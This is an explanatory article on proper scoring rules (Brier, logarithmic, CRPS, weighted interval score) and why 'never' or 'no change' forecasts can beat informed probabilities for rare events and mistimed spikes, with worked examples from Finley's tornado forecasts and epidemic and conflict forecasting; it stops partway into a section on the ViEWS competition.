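# Scoring forecasts of rare events and sudden changes

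## What is a proper scoring rule?

A scoring rule is a formula that gives a forecast a numerical score based on the outcome. Weather services, epidemiologists, economists and public platforms such as Metaculus, where people put probabilities on future events, use scoring rules to compare forecasters. A rule is *proper* if a forecaster cannot improve her expected score by reporting something other than what she believes. This guarantee is easy to misread when events are rare or changes are sudden, because someone who always predicts that nothing will happen is right nearly every time.

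In the spring of 1884, J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, stated twice a day whether conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States were favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes. He counted "favourable" as a forecast of a tornado and "unfavourable" as a forecast of none, and published the percentage he got right for each month and district. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools the three months of forecasts into one table.

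| | Tornado seen | No tornado seen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months after his paper came out, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%.

Yet Finley's forecasts did carry information. A tornado followed 28% of his warnings and under 1% of his all-clears, compared with 1.8% of all occasions. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, tests the table and finds an association far too strong to be due to chance. Percentage correct doesn't reflect this association because, even after a warning, "no tornado" was the more likely outcome. If Finley had changed all 100 warnings to all-clears, he would have lost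 28 correct forecasts and gained 72. When the chance of an event never rises above one half, even well-informed warnings can't be expected to increase the number of correct forecasts.

Finley's critics proposed other measures. Gilbert's subtracts the hits expected by chance, and gave Finley 0.216 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The philosopher C. S. Peirce subtracted the rate of false alarms from the rate of hits and got 0.523. Always forecasting "no tornado" scores zero on both. But these measures still score yes-or-no forecasts, which were a poor record of what Finley knew. A 28% chance justifies saying that conditions are "favourable for tornadoes", but not that "there will be a tornado". Wilson, writing on forecast verification, points out that a categorical forecast is almost always a hedge, since the forecaster rarely believes the chance is 0% or 100%.

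### The definition, and a proof for the Brier score

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that verification schemes tempted forecasters into "playing the system". To remove this temptation, he proposed having them state probabilities and scoring those.

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability $q$ and reports $p$. Let $y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let $S(p, y)$ be her penalty. By her own lights she expects a penalty of

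$$q\,S(p,1) + (1-q)\,S(p,0).$$

The rule is proper if, whatever her belief $q$, no report gives a lower expected penalty than $p = q$. It is strictly proper if every other report gives a higher one. (Conventions differ on the sign. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat scores as rewards; every score below is a penalty, so lower is better.)

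The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

$$\text{Brier}(p,y) = (p-y)^2.$$

A forecast of 10% scores 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. (Brier himself added up the squared errors for "yes" and for "no", which doubles the number.) Strict properness takes one line of algebra. The expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

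The forecaster cannot change $q(1-q)$, which comes from the uncertainty of the event. The other term, $(p-q)^2$, is her regret, the amount she expects to lose by reporting $p$ instead of her belief $q$. It is zero only when $p = q$.

Absolute error, $|p-y|$, is not a proper scoring rule, though it looks just as reasonable. A forecaster who believes the chance is 10% and reports 10% expects a penalty of $0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$. If she reports zero, she expects a penalty of only 0.10. Reporting zero minimizes her expected penalty whenever she believes the chance is below one half. Zhang and Ding, in *Scoring Rules*, give an equivalent example with rewards instead of penalties. A forecaster who earns points equal to the probability she put on the outcome, and who believes the chance is 60%, does best to report 100%.

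Gneiting and Raftery show that percentage correct is proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster who believes the probability is 28% gets her best expected score by reporting 28%, but any other report below one half does equally well, because they all count as "no".

Finley's forecasts beat "never" on the Brier score if we replace each of his warnings with a probability of 28% and each all-clear with 0.85%. This is generous to him, since these are the frequencies in his own table and he couldn't have known them in advance. His average score is then 0.0153, compared with 0.0182 for "never" and 0.0179 for a constant forecast of the base rate, 1.8%. His original yes/no calls, read as 100% and 0%, score 0.0339. The yes/no format discarded most of the information in his forecasts.

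The logarithmic score is the other standard choice for events:

$$\text{Log}(p,y) = -\ln(\text{probability given to what happened}).$$

Under the logarithmic score, a forecast of 10% scores 2.30 if the event happens and 0.11 if it doesn't. This score is strictly proper too, because the derivative of the expected score, $-q/p + (1-q)/(1-p)$, is zero only at $p=q$. It differs from the Brier score mainly for probabilities near 0 or 1. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, whereas the Brier score never exceeds 1. For a quantity on a continuous scale, the score uses the forecaster's probability density at the observed value instead of a probability.

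### Scores for numerical forecasts

Many forecasts concern a quantity, such as next week's hospital admissions. A full forecast is then a distribution, which one can write as a function $F(x)$ giving the probability that the outcome will be $x$ or lower. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\big)^2\,dx,$$

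where $\mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}$ is 1 if the outcome turned out to be $x$ or lower and 0 otherwise. The formula is less forbidding than it looks. Pick any threshold $x$, say 15 admissions. The forecast implies a probability $F(15)$ for the yes/no event "15 or fewer", and the expression under the integral is the Brier score of that probability. The CRPS adds these Brier scores up over every possible threshold.

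For example, a forecast might give equal chances to 10 and 20 admissions. If 20 people come in, then at each threshold between 10 and 20 the forecast gave a 50% chance to an event that didn't happen, for a Brier score of 0.25. At all other thresholds it was certain and correct, so the CRPS is $0.25 \times 10 = 2.5$. If 30 people come in, the forecast was also certain and wrong at each threshold between 20 and 30. Each of these adds 1, for a total of 12.5.

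If the forecast is a single number $m$, $F$ jumps from 0 to 1 at $m$. The forecast is then completely wrong at every threshold between $m$ and $y$ and completely right at all others, so the integral is $|m-y|$. The CRPS of a point forecast is therefore its absolute error, in the same units as the quantity (such as admissions), and one can compare point forecasts and distributions on a single scale. Absolute error failed above as a score for a probability. That doesn't contradict this result, because the error here is in the quantity itself and the forecaster can still report a whole distribution.

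Forecasters often supply quantiles instead of a full distribution. The quantile at level $\tau$ is the value that the outcome should stay at or below with probability $\tau$. The quantile score, or pinball score, for a reported quantile $r$ is

$$\text{QS}_\tau(r,y) = \big(\mathbf{1}\{y \le r\} - \tau\big)(r-y).$$

If a forecaster reports a 90% quantile of $r = 90$ admissions, an outcome of 120 gives a penalty of $0.9 \times 30 = 27$ and an outcome of 60 gives a penalty of $0.1 \times 30 = 3$. The penalty per admission is nine times as large when $r$ is too low as when it is too high. Raising $r$ slightly therefore lowers her expected penalty as long as she sees more than a 10% chance of an outcome above it. The score is proper because her expected penalty is smallest when she reports her actual 90% quantile.

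Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, describe the weighted interval score (WIS), which they recommend for epidemic forecasts. It starts from the interval score of a central prediction interval from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the outcome with probability $1-\alpha$:

$$\text{IS}_\alpha = (u-l) + \tfrac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbf{1}\{y<l\} + \tfrac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf{1}\{y>u\}.$$

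A forecaster pays for the width of her interval, and pays again if the outcome lands outside it. With $K$ such intervals and a median $m$,

$$\text{WIS} = \frac{1}{K+\frac12}\Big(\tfrac12|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\tfrac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\text{IS}_{\alpha_k}\Big).$$

Suppose the median is 60 admissions, the 80% interval runs from 40 to 90, and 120 people are admitted. The interval score is $50 + 10 \times 30 = 350$, and the WIS is $(30 + 35)/1.5 = 43.3$. A point forecast of 60 would have scored 60. Twice the average of the quantile scores at 40, 60 and 90 is also 43.3, because the two formulas are equivalent. With many evenly spaced intervals, the WIS approaches the CRPS.

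Tuning forecasts to an improper score can make them much worse on real data. Gneiting and Raftery studied 16,015 forecasts of sea-level pressure, each from five runs of a weather model. The runs agreed too closely, with typical errors 1.55 times the spread between them. Gneiting and Raftery then calculated what factor to multiply the spread by to get the best average score. The best factor was 1.62 under the CRPS and 2.41 under the logarithmic score. It was 0.05 under the linear score, which is improper and equals the density the forecast gave to the outcome. Tuning to the linear score would have cut the width of already overconfident forecasts to a twentieth.

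### Calibration and sharpness

A forecaster is calibrated if her probabilities match how often events happen. For example, when she says 30%, the event happens about 30% of the time. Brier published a set of 85 rain forecasts that were not calibrated. When the forecasters gave rain a chance of 80% or more, it rained only half the time.

Calibration alone isn't worth much. The constant forecast of 1.8% for tornadoes is perfectly calibrated over Finley's three months but doesn't distinguish one day from another. It lacks sharpness, which is the concentration of the forecasts themselves, as with probabilities near 0 or 1, or narrow distributions. Gneiting and Raftery state the aim as the sharpest forecasts possible subject to calibration, and proper scores measure both at once. In the tornado example, the 28%/0.85% forecasts and the constant 1.8% both match the observed frequencies, so the difference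 between their scores, 0.0153 and 0.0179, comes entirely from sharpness. The "never a tornado" forecast is as sharp as possible and miscalibrated by only 1.8 percentage points, which largely explains why it is so hard to beat.

### Rare events, extreme values and breaks in a trend

People use "rare" and "sudden" for several different things, and the choice of score depends on which one they mean.

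A rare event is a yes/no outcome with a low base rate, like a tornado in a given district on a given afternoon. The Brier and logarithmic scores apply to it directly. An extreme value is a numerical outcome far out in the tail of its usual distribution. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, follow this usage but note that the literature has no single definition. The size of an extreme value matters, and the CRPS or WIS takes it into account. One can turn any number into an event by setting a threshold, such as "more than 150 admissions", but then 151 and 600 count as the same outcome.

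Whether a value breaks a trend depends more on the values before it than on how high or low it is. Flu admissions in January may be among the highest of the year and still be expected. Sales that have grown by a tenth every year and then stay flat have broken their trend without reaching an extreme value. Spikes and discontinuities are two different kinds of sudden change. A spike is a large, short-lived departure of a quantity from its recent level. A discontinuity is a change much larger than the previous trend would give over the same time, such as ten years' worth of progress in one year, and the quantity need not fall back afterwards.

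The status-quo forecast is that the event won't happen or, for a quantity, that it will keep its last value. For a growing series, this differs from assuming that growth will continue.

### What properness does not promise

Properness concerns how a forecaster's expected score depends on what she reports, given what she believes. It doesn't tell us whether her belief is accurate. If she only wants to finish first in a contest, a long shot may be a better plan than maximizing her expected score, so a proper rule may not lead her to report what she believes.

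Proper scores can disagree about which of two flawed forecasts is better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) points out that such disagreements can persist even with infinite data, although the true distribution would score best in the long run under all of them. Bracher and colleagues give an example with a single outcome. One forecast of a count has a mean of 60 and a wide spread, another has a mean of 80 and a narrower spread, and the count turns out to be 190. The wide forecast gets the better logarithmic score (9.37 against 9.69) because it gave 190 slightly more probability, but the narrow one gets the better WIS (87.8 against 103.9) because its quantiles were closer to 190. Which score to prefer depends on how the forecast will be used. For a hospital planning beds, I'd say closeness to the outcome matters more than the probability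 assigned to it.

The better forecaster may not be ahead after only a few outcomes. Suppose the chance of rain is 60% each day, independently, and one forecaster says 60% while another says 80%. The forecaster who gives the true probability has the better expected Brier score, 0.24 against 0.28. But if it rains on the first day, which is more likely than not, the overconfident forecaster scores 0.04 against 0.16 and takes the lead. After ten days, she has about a 17% chance of being ahead and about a 21% chance of being tied.

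## Why can "it won't happen" beat a good probability?

A forecaster who always answers "it won't happen" is reporting a probability of zero. Let $q$ now stand for the true chance of the event. Her regret under the Brier score is $q^2$, which is tiny for a rare event (0.0004 if $q$ is 2%). A forecaster who states another probability $p$ has a regret of $(p-q)^2$, so she does better in expectation only if $p$ is closer to $q$ than zero is. When $q is close to zero, even a small overestimate can make her do worse than a forecast of zero.

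### The twofold rule

The stated probability beats zero when $(p-q)^2 < q^2$. Expanding the square and cancelling $q^2$ leaves $p^2 < 2pq$, and dividing by $p$ gives

$$p < 2q.$$

A forecast that understates the risk always has a better expected score than "never", and one that overstates it has a worse expected score only if it is more than twice the true chance. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) give this twofold rule for true chances below one half in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*.

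Finley's tornado warnings fit the rule. Read as forecasts of 100%, they overstated a 28% risk more than threefold and lost to "never".

The rule also works for groups of forecasts, with the observed frequency in place of $q$. A hundred forecasts of 10% beat "never" if the event happens more than five times. If the forecasts are calibrated, it will happen about ten times, twice the break-even number. A calibrated forecaster's average gain over "never" is the average of $p^2$, which is 0.0029 for Finley's forecasts if they are read as 28% and 0.85%.

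### A 2% risk under the Brier and logarithmic scores

For the logarithmic score, regret takes a different form. A forecaster who reports $p$ has an expected score of $-q\ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$. Subtracting the expected score of the true probability, $-q\ln q - (1-q)\ln(1-q)$, gives

$$q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Like the Brier regret, it is zero when $p=q$ and positive otherwise. The table compares the two when the true chance is 2%.

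| Reported probability | Brier regret | Logarithmic regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0004 | infinite |
| 0.1% | 0.00036 | 0.041 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0039 |
| 2% | 0 | 0 |
| 4% | 0.0004 | 0.0063 |
| 10% | 0.0064 | 0.051 |

Regret under the Brier score depends only on how many percentage points the forecast is from the true probability. If the true probability is 2%, "one in a thousand" and "never" have nearly the same regret, because both are about two points too low. A forecast of 10% is eight points too high and has 16 times the regret of "never". *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) notes that the Brier score penalizes overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally.

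Under the logarithmic score, ratios matter. When both probabilities are small, the regret is approximately

$$q\,(r - 1 - \ln r), \qquad r = p/q,$$

so what counts is how many times too high or too low the report is. As the report falls towards zero, $-\ln r$ grows without limit, which is why "never" has an infinite regret. The score is also much more sensitive to small errors at low probabilities. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) approximates the regret of a small error as half its square times a factor, which is 2 everywhere for the Brier score and $1/(q(1-q))$ for the logarithmic score. By that formula, a small error costs about 13 times as much at 2% as at 50%.

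In the table, a report of 0.1% has a smaller regret than a report of 10% under both scores, even though 0.1% is 20 times too low and 10% is only five times too high. The logarithmic score therefore doesn't always favour people who warn. For errors of the same ratio, it penalises overstatement more. Doubling the true 2% gives a regret of 0.0063, while halving it gives 0.0039. A report has to fall to about 0.06%, or one chance in 1,700, before its regret matches that of 10%. Under the logarithmic score, an exaggerated warning does better than a forecast of exactly zero, but it can still have a larger regret than a forecast of "almost certainly not".

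### Fifty questions with a 2% risk

Regret is an average over possible outcomes. An event with a 2% probability doesn't happen 98% of the time, and in those cases a forecaster who said zero gets a better score than anyone who gave a higher probability, including the true one. This holds under both scores. Counting the questions on which each forecaster scored better would therefore heavily favour "never", even if the scores are proper.

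Over 50 independent questions of this kind, the chance that no event occurs is $0.98^{50}$, or 36%. The zero forecast then has a perfect score on every question and wins for certain. These are the total Brier scores for four forecasters who each give the same answer every time:

| Events in 50 | Chance | Always 0 | Always 0.1% | Always 2% | Always 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 0 | 0.00005 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
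| 1 | 37% | 1 | 0.998 | 0.98 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 19% | 2 | 1.996 | 1.94 | 2.10 |
| 3 | 6% | 3 | 2.994 | 2.90 | 2.90 |

The 2% forecaster beats "never" if at least one event occurs, which happens 64% of the time. With one event, though, her lead is only 0.02 on a total of about 1, and judging forecasters reliably from such small differences takes far more than 50 questions. The 10% forecaster beats "never" only if at least three events occur, which happens 8% of the time.

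Under the logarithmic score, the same first event gives the forecaster who says "never" an infinite penalty, so every other forecaster in the table overtakes it. But the forecaster who says 10% still loses to the one who says 0.1% when fewer than two events occur, which happens 74% of the time.

A low Brier score also doesn't show that a forecaster has skill. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) points out that the score is low whenever events are very rare or very common. If an event has a 2% risk, always forecasting 0% takes no skill and has an expected Brier score of 0.0200, while forecasting the true probability has an expected score of 0.0196.

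### Which score suits rare events?

Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, argued that meteorologists should stop using it. He took an event with a true chance of 1 in 10 and compared a forecast of zero with a forecast of 1 in 4. The zero forecast gets the better Brier score, by 1/80 on average. Jewson called the zero forecast "a disaster", since every occurrence of the event refutes it, and considered 1 in 4 not so bad. He gave a second example with a true chance of 1 in 1,000 and a forecast of 1 in 400. He proposed ranking forecasts instead by their likelihood, the probability they gave to everything that happened. This amounts to using the logarithmic score.

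Both of his examples overstate the risk by a factor of 2.5, just enough for a forecast of zero to get the better expected Brier score. If the forecast had been 1 in 6 instead of 1 in 4, the Brier score would have ranked it above zero, as he thought it should. The likelihood is higher for 1 in 4 than for zero only in samples where the event happens at least once, not in every sample as he claimed. With a risk of 1 in 1,000, a run of 500 forecasts has a 61% chance of containing no event, and zero then has the higher likelihood as well as the better Brier score. His warning that the Brier score will "over-encourage" forecasts near zero is mistaken if he meant that forecasters gain by reporting lower probabilities than they believe, because the Brier regret is smallest when the forecast equals the true probability.

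His intuition about ratios is still partly right. If a precaution costs 1% of the damage it would prevent, it is worth taking when the risk is above 1%. With a true risk of 2%, someone relying on a forecast of 10% would correctly take it, while someone relying on 0.1% would not. The 10% forecast is therefore more useful for this decision, although it does worse on both scores. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) shows that the logarithmic score gives more weight than the Brier score to decisions that depend on very low or very high probabilities. But the logarithmic score also averages over many decisions that this person doesn't face.

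Metaculus uses logarithmic scores because it wants to forecast consequential events with probabilities below 10% or above 90%, where it considers this score more sensitive. *Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves using convolutional neural networks* (2022) also calls the logarithmic score better suited to rare events. Waghmare and Ziegel note that Good Judgment Open, another public forecasting platform, uses the Brier score.

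#### Arguments from first principles

Some defenders of the logarithmic score argue that it is the only acceptable score. Benedetti (2010), in *Scoring Rules for Forecast Verification*, derives it from three requirements: scores for separate forecasts should add up, the score should depend only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred (locality), and it should be strictly proper. McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, derives the same rule from weaker mathematical assumptions than earlier proofs needed.

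Locality is a weak reason to prefer one scoring rule over another for yes/no events, because all scores for such events are local. A forecaster who gave 2% to what happened must have given 98% to the alternative, so any score, including the Brier score, depends only on the probability of what happened. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) states the uniqueness result for questions with more than two possible answers, so locality is a good argument for someone who wants one rule for every kind of question.

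Bickel also argues that the logarithmic score agrees with Bayesian updating, and this argument does apply here. If one of 50 events happens, a forecaster who always said 2% finishes 2.05 points ahead of one who always said 0.1%. The 2% forecaster therefore gave the results $e^{2.05}$, or about 7.8, times as much probability, so someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now favour her by 7.8 to 1. Differences in Brier scores can't be converted into odds in this way.

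On the other side, the economist Reinhard Selten argued in 1998 for a property he called neutrality. By Bickel's account, this requires the regret to stay the same if the truth and the report are swapped, and Selten proved that only the quadratic rule, of which the Brier score is a version, satisfies it. The Brier regret is 0.0064 both for reporting 10% when the truth is 2% and for reporting 2% when the truth is 10%. The logarithmic regrets are 0.051 and 0.084, respectively. Neutrality is attractive if two theories disagree and there is no reason to treat one's errors as worse than the other's. For a disaster, there usually is such a reason, because missing a real risk may do far more harm than worrying about a small one.

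#### Infinite penalties and clipping

The logarithmic score is difficult to use in practice because people do give probabilities of zero. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020), a study of forecasts on Good Judgment Open, found that probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 were "not uncommon". If just one such forecast is wrong, the forecaster's average penalty is infinite, however good the rest of her record. The usual remedy is to clip the forecasts, replacing zero with a small floor such as 0.1%. The study used the Brier score instead, on the grounds that it was hard to justify one adjustment over another.

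The choice of floor can decide who wins, even when the forecasts stay the same. Suppose one event happens in the same 50 questions. If the scorer treats "never" as 0.1%, that forecast gets a total of 6.96 and beats a constant forecast of 10%, which gets 7.47. If the scorer treats "never" as 0.01%, its total is 9.22 and it loses.

Clipping can also make the score improper. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to forecast events by rewarding it according to its scores. They mainly used the Brier score, but also tested a logarithmic score with a floor under the probability given to the actual outcome. They point out that the floor makes this score improper. Suppose the floor is 0.1% and the true risk is 0.05%. If the event happens, reports of 0.05% and zero get the same penalty, because both count as 0.1%. If it doesn't happen, zero gets the better score, so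 a forecaster who knows the true risk still does better on average by reporting zero.

The distortion also affects risks above the floor. At a true risk of 0.2%, a forecast of zero has an expected penalty of 0.0138 under this version, compared with 0.0144 for a forecast of 0.2%. Reporting zero has a lower expected penalty than reporting the true risk until that risk reaches about 0.27%, or 2.7 times the floor. The scorer can avoid this by clipping the forecast before scoring it, so that a forecast of zero is scored as 0.1% whether or not the event happens. The score then stays proper, though it can't distinguish between reports below the floor. The Brier score needs no floor, and *RCProb* (2026), a paper on extracting rules from machine-learning classifiers, reports it alongside the logarithmic score partly for that reason.

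Even when nobody forecasts a probability of zero, one outcome can dominate a logarithmic comparison. Suppose the true risk is 2%, one forecaster always says 2%, and another always says 1 in 100,000. When an event occurs, the second forecaster loses as many points relative to the first as she gains over 376 questions on which nothing happens. Under the Brier score, she needs only 99 such questions to recover. The larger penalty is fair if she badly misjudged the risk, but hard to defend if someone recorded the outcome incorrectly or settled a vaguely worded question on a technicality. Serafini and colleagues list this sensitivity to a few observations as a drawback of likelihood-based comparisons of earthquake forecasts. They still suggest that the logarithmic score may be right for alarm systems, where false certainty can lead to deaths, and the Brier score where overconfidence is less dangerous.

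#### Probabilities and alarms

Forecasters sometimes exaggerate a risk on purpose. A guide to forecast verification from CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, gives the example of fog at airports. Missing fog is so harmful that forecasting it too often may be justified, even though scores based on squared errors penalise this harshly. The penalty is appropriate if the forecast is a probability. An airport that should prepare for fog at a 2% risk can set its alarm at 2%, so the forecaster doesn't need to raise the forecast to 10%. Doing so would give a less accurate probability to users who should act at other risk levels.

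### Do proper scores reward the status quo?

Some scores reward forecasters for saying "never". Earthquake researchers have ranked forecasts with a parimutuel gambling score, in which forecasters divide a stake between "event" and "no event" according to their probabilities, and those who bet on what happened share the pot. Serafini and colleagues prove that this score is generally improper. In one of their cases, the true risk is 0.1% and the score compares each forecast with a reference model that gives 0.4%. A forecaster who knows the true risk expects to win 0.0009 of her stake by reporting it and 0.0010 by reporting zero, even though she believes an earthquake is possible.

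Under both the Brier score and the unclipped logarithmic score, a forecaster has no reason to replace her own probability with "never", even if she is unsure how large the risk is. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that the risk is 0.5% and a 20% chance that it is 8%. Her overall probability for the event is 2%. This is probably four times too high, in which case "never" has the better expected Brier score, by 0.0002. But if the risk is 8%, her 2% beats "never" by 0.0028. Weighting the two cases by their chances, she expects 2% to beat "never" by 0.0004, and any report other than 2% would worsen her expected score.

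A forecaster who wants the best expected result under a proper score should not round a small probability down to zero, although contest prizes can change what she wants. The charge that proper scores reward the status quo is therefore false about incentives, but it is partly true about rankings. When the Brier score ranks "never" above a forecaster who overstates a rare risk more than twofold, that ranking is right only if the user cares about errors in percentage points. And when a short run of questions contains no event, "never" finishes first under both scores, ahead even of the forecaster who knew the exact risk.

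## Why do single-number and mistimed forecasts of a spike lose to "no change"?

If a forecaster can report only one number, her best answer is often "no change", even when she thinks a spike is quite likely. If she can state a probability instead, she has no reason to round a small risk down to zero. When she predicts a spike and it arrives a week later than she predicted, she can score worse than someone who didn't expect one at all.

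### What absolute and squared error ask for

Suppose a weekly count is 100, and a forecaster gives a 70% chance that it will stay there next week and a 30% chance that it will jump to 1,000. Her best single-number forecast depends on how the scorer measures error.

| Report | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 270 | 243,000 |
| 370 | 378 | 170,100 |
| 1,000 | 630 | 567,000 |

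Under absolute error, her best report is the median of her beliefs. Raising the report by one adds one to the error if the outcome is lower and subtracts one if it is higher, so it reduces the expected error only while a higher outcome is more likely than not. Here the count has a 70% chance of staying at 100, so the median is 100. She should still report 100 if the chance of a jump is 49% and the count could reach a million, because the size of the possible jump doesn't change the median.

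Under squared error, the best report is the mean, $0.7 \times 100 + 0.3 \times 1{,}000 = 370$. As with the Brier score, the regret of any other report is its squared distance from the best one. A report therefore beats "no change" only if the change it predicts is less than twice the expected change. This is the $p < 2q$ rule with changes in place of probabilities. The expected rise here is 270, so a report of 1,000, which predicts a rise of 900, exceeds the limit of 540 and loses to "no change".

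A scoring function is *consistent* for a summary, such as the median, if a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting that summary of her beliefs (Taggart, 2021, *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*). Consistency plays the same role for single-number forecasts as properness does for probability forecasts. Absolute error is consistent for the median and squared error for the mean, so neither is faulty. But when "100" wins under absolute error, it wins as an estimate of the median, which is almost no guide to the risk of a jump.

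The mean does respond to that risk, but it can't show what kind of risk it is. A 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 60% chance of two deaths both have a mean of 1.2, and they call for very different preparations. (I have adapted this from Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025), in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge*; their second case has one death instead of two, which gives a mean of 0.6.)

A forecaster who can report her whole distribution doesn't have to reduce it to a single number. Her CRPS is 81 if the count stays at 100 and 441 if it jumps, for an average of 189. The "no change" forecast of 100 scores 0 if the count stays there and 900 if it jumps, for an average of 270. She now beats "no change" on average, although she still loses to it in seven weeks out of ten.

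### The double penalty for bad timing

Sometimes a forecaster is sure that a spike is coming but doesn't know when. Suppose a series will stay at 10 for five weeks except for one week at 100, and each week is equally likely to be the one. She could name a week, forecast 10 throughout, or give each week a 20% chance of the spike. These are the total errors over the five weeks, using absolute error for the first two forecasts and the CRPS for the third:

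| Forecast | Possible totals | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 in one named week, 10 in the others | 0 or 180 | 144 |
| 10 every week | 90 | 90 |
| 20% chance of 100 every week | 72 | 72 |

If she names the wrong week, her forecast is off by 90 in that week and by another 90 in the week the spike comes, for which she had forecast 10. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. The flat forecast also misses the spike, but its total error is only 90. With a chance $p$ of naming the right week, her expected error is $180(1-p)$, so she beats the flat forecast only if $p$ is above one half. This is the median rule again, since the median for each week is 10 unless that week has more than a 50% chance of the spike.

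Squared error doesn't remove the problem. Guessing which week will spike has an expected total squared error of 12,960, while forecasting 10 every week has a total of 8,100. The best single-number forecast is the mean, 28, every week, with a total of 6,480. Someone who saw that forecast would expect five slightly busy weeks and would not learn that one of them was certain to reach 100.

The distribution scores 57.6 in the week of the spike and 3.6 in each of the other four, for a total of 72 whichever week the spike comes. The forecaster has the same information as when she had to name a week, but she is now sure to finish 18 points ahead of the flat forecast, whereas before she expected to finish 54 points behind it. Most of that expected deficit came from having to state a single value for each week.

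Her advantage is smaller if the spike may not come at all. With a 50% chance of a spike in the five weeks, the flat forecast has an expected total of 45 and her distribution has 40.5. If no spike comes, the flat forecast does better, with a total of 0 compared with her 4.5.

### Scores that tolerate displacement

A weekly score gives no credit for getting the timing of a spike nearly right. If the spike comes in week 3, forecasting it for week 2 scores no better than forecasting it for week 5, though the week 2 forecast would have been far more useful to a hospital. Several kinds of score are designed to correct this, but not all of them are proper.

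Meteorologists use neighbourhood scores, which compare a forecast with what happened across a whole window of space or time. One of the best known is the fractions skill score. For each window, it takes the fraction $f$ of grid squares (or weeks) in which the forecast exceeds some threshold, and the fraction $o$ in which the observations do. Over many windows, the score is

$$1 - \frac{\sum (f-o)^2}{\sum f^2 + \sum o^2},$$

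where 1 is perfect. With one five-week window and a threshold of 50, naming any single week gets a perfect 1, because the forecast and the observations both exceed the threshold in one week out of five. The flat forecast gets 0.

This solves the timing problem, but the score isn't proper, because the forecast also appears in the denominator. A forecaster can therefore gain by exaggerating. Suppose rain fills 4% of windows, the others are dry, and she can't tell which will be rainy. She scores about 0.08 if she forecasts a fraction of 4% everywhere, and 0.20 if she forecasts 20%.

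A safer way to allow for displacement is to ask about the window directly. "Will the count exceed 50 in any of the next five weeks?" is a yes/no question, for which the Brier score is proper. But the scorer must ask the forecaster that question, not apply the tolerance afterwards. If the question is about week 3 but the scorer also counts a spike in week 2 or 4 as "yes", a forecaster who believes the chance for week 3 is 20% does best to report 60%.

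Other scores penalize a forecast by how far its spike must move to match the real one. Conflict researchers use one called the pseudo-Earth Mover Divergence, which gives partial credit for violence forecast close to the right place and month. In the simplest case, the penalty is the number of weeks between the two spikes, and reporting the median date minimizes the expected penalty. But if the spike has a 45% chance of coming in week 1, a 10% chance in week 3 and a 45% chance in week 5, the median is week 3, the least likely of the three.

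Scoring the whole path addresses a different weakness of weekly scores. Suppose two forecasters both give each of five weeks a 20% chance of the spike. The first knows there will be exactly one spike, while the second treats the weeks as independent, which leaves a 33% chance of none. Their weekly scores are identical. The logarithmic score for the full path gives the first a penalty of 1.61 and the second 2.50, because the first gave the actual path a probability of 20% and the second gave it only 8%.

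The energy score, which extends the CRPS to paths, also separates them. It is the average distance between the forecast paths and the actual path, minus half the average distance between two paths drawn from the forecast. With ordinary straight-line distance, the first forecaster gets 50.9, the second an average of 55.2 and the flat forecast 90. Both path scores are proper, but under either one a near miss scores no better than a distant one. Naming a single week still loses to the flat forecast under the energy score, with an expected score of 101.8.

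Finally, the scorer can ask for the peak's height and date separately. The CRPS is proper for the height, and the logarithmic or Brier score is proper for the date. In the five-week example, the forecaster is certain that the peak will be 100 and gets a perfect score for height, while the flat forecast is off by 90. Her ignorance of the date affects only her score for the date. Asking separately seems the clearest remedy when there is one main peak, as in many epidemics. It works less well for a series with several similar peaks, and it doesn't let a forecaster express a belief that a late peak would also be high.

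### The first ViEWS competition

The Violence Early-Warning System (ViEWS), a research project that forecasts deaths in armed conflict, met these problems in a competition it ran in 2020. *Lessons from an escalation prediction competition* (Hegre, Vesco and Colaresi, 2022) explains that earlier systems were good at finding places where violence was likely to continue but tended to miss escalations and sudden ends to fighting. ViEWS therefore asked for forecasts of change. Fifteen teams made forecasts for African countries, for grid cells about 55 kilometres across, or for both.

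If $X_t$ is the number of deaths in month $t$ and the forecaster has data up to $s$ months earlier, the target was

$$Y = \ln(X_t + 1) - \ln(X_{t-s} + 1).$$

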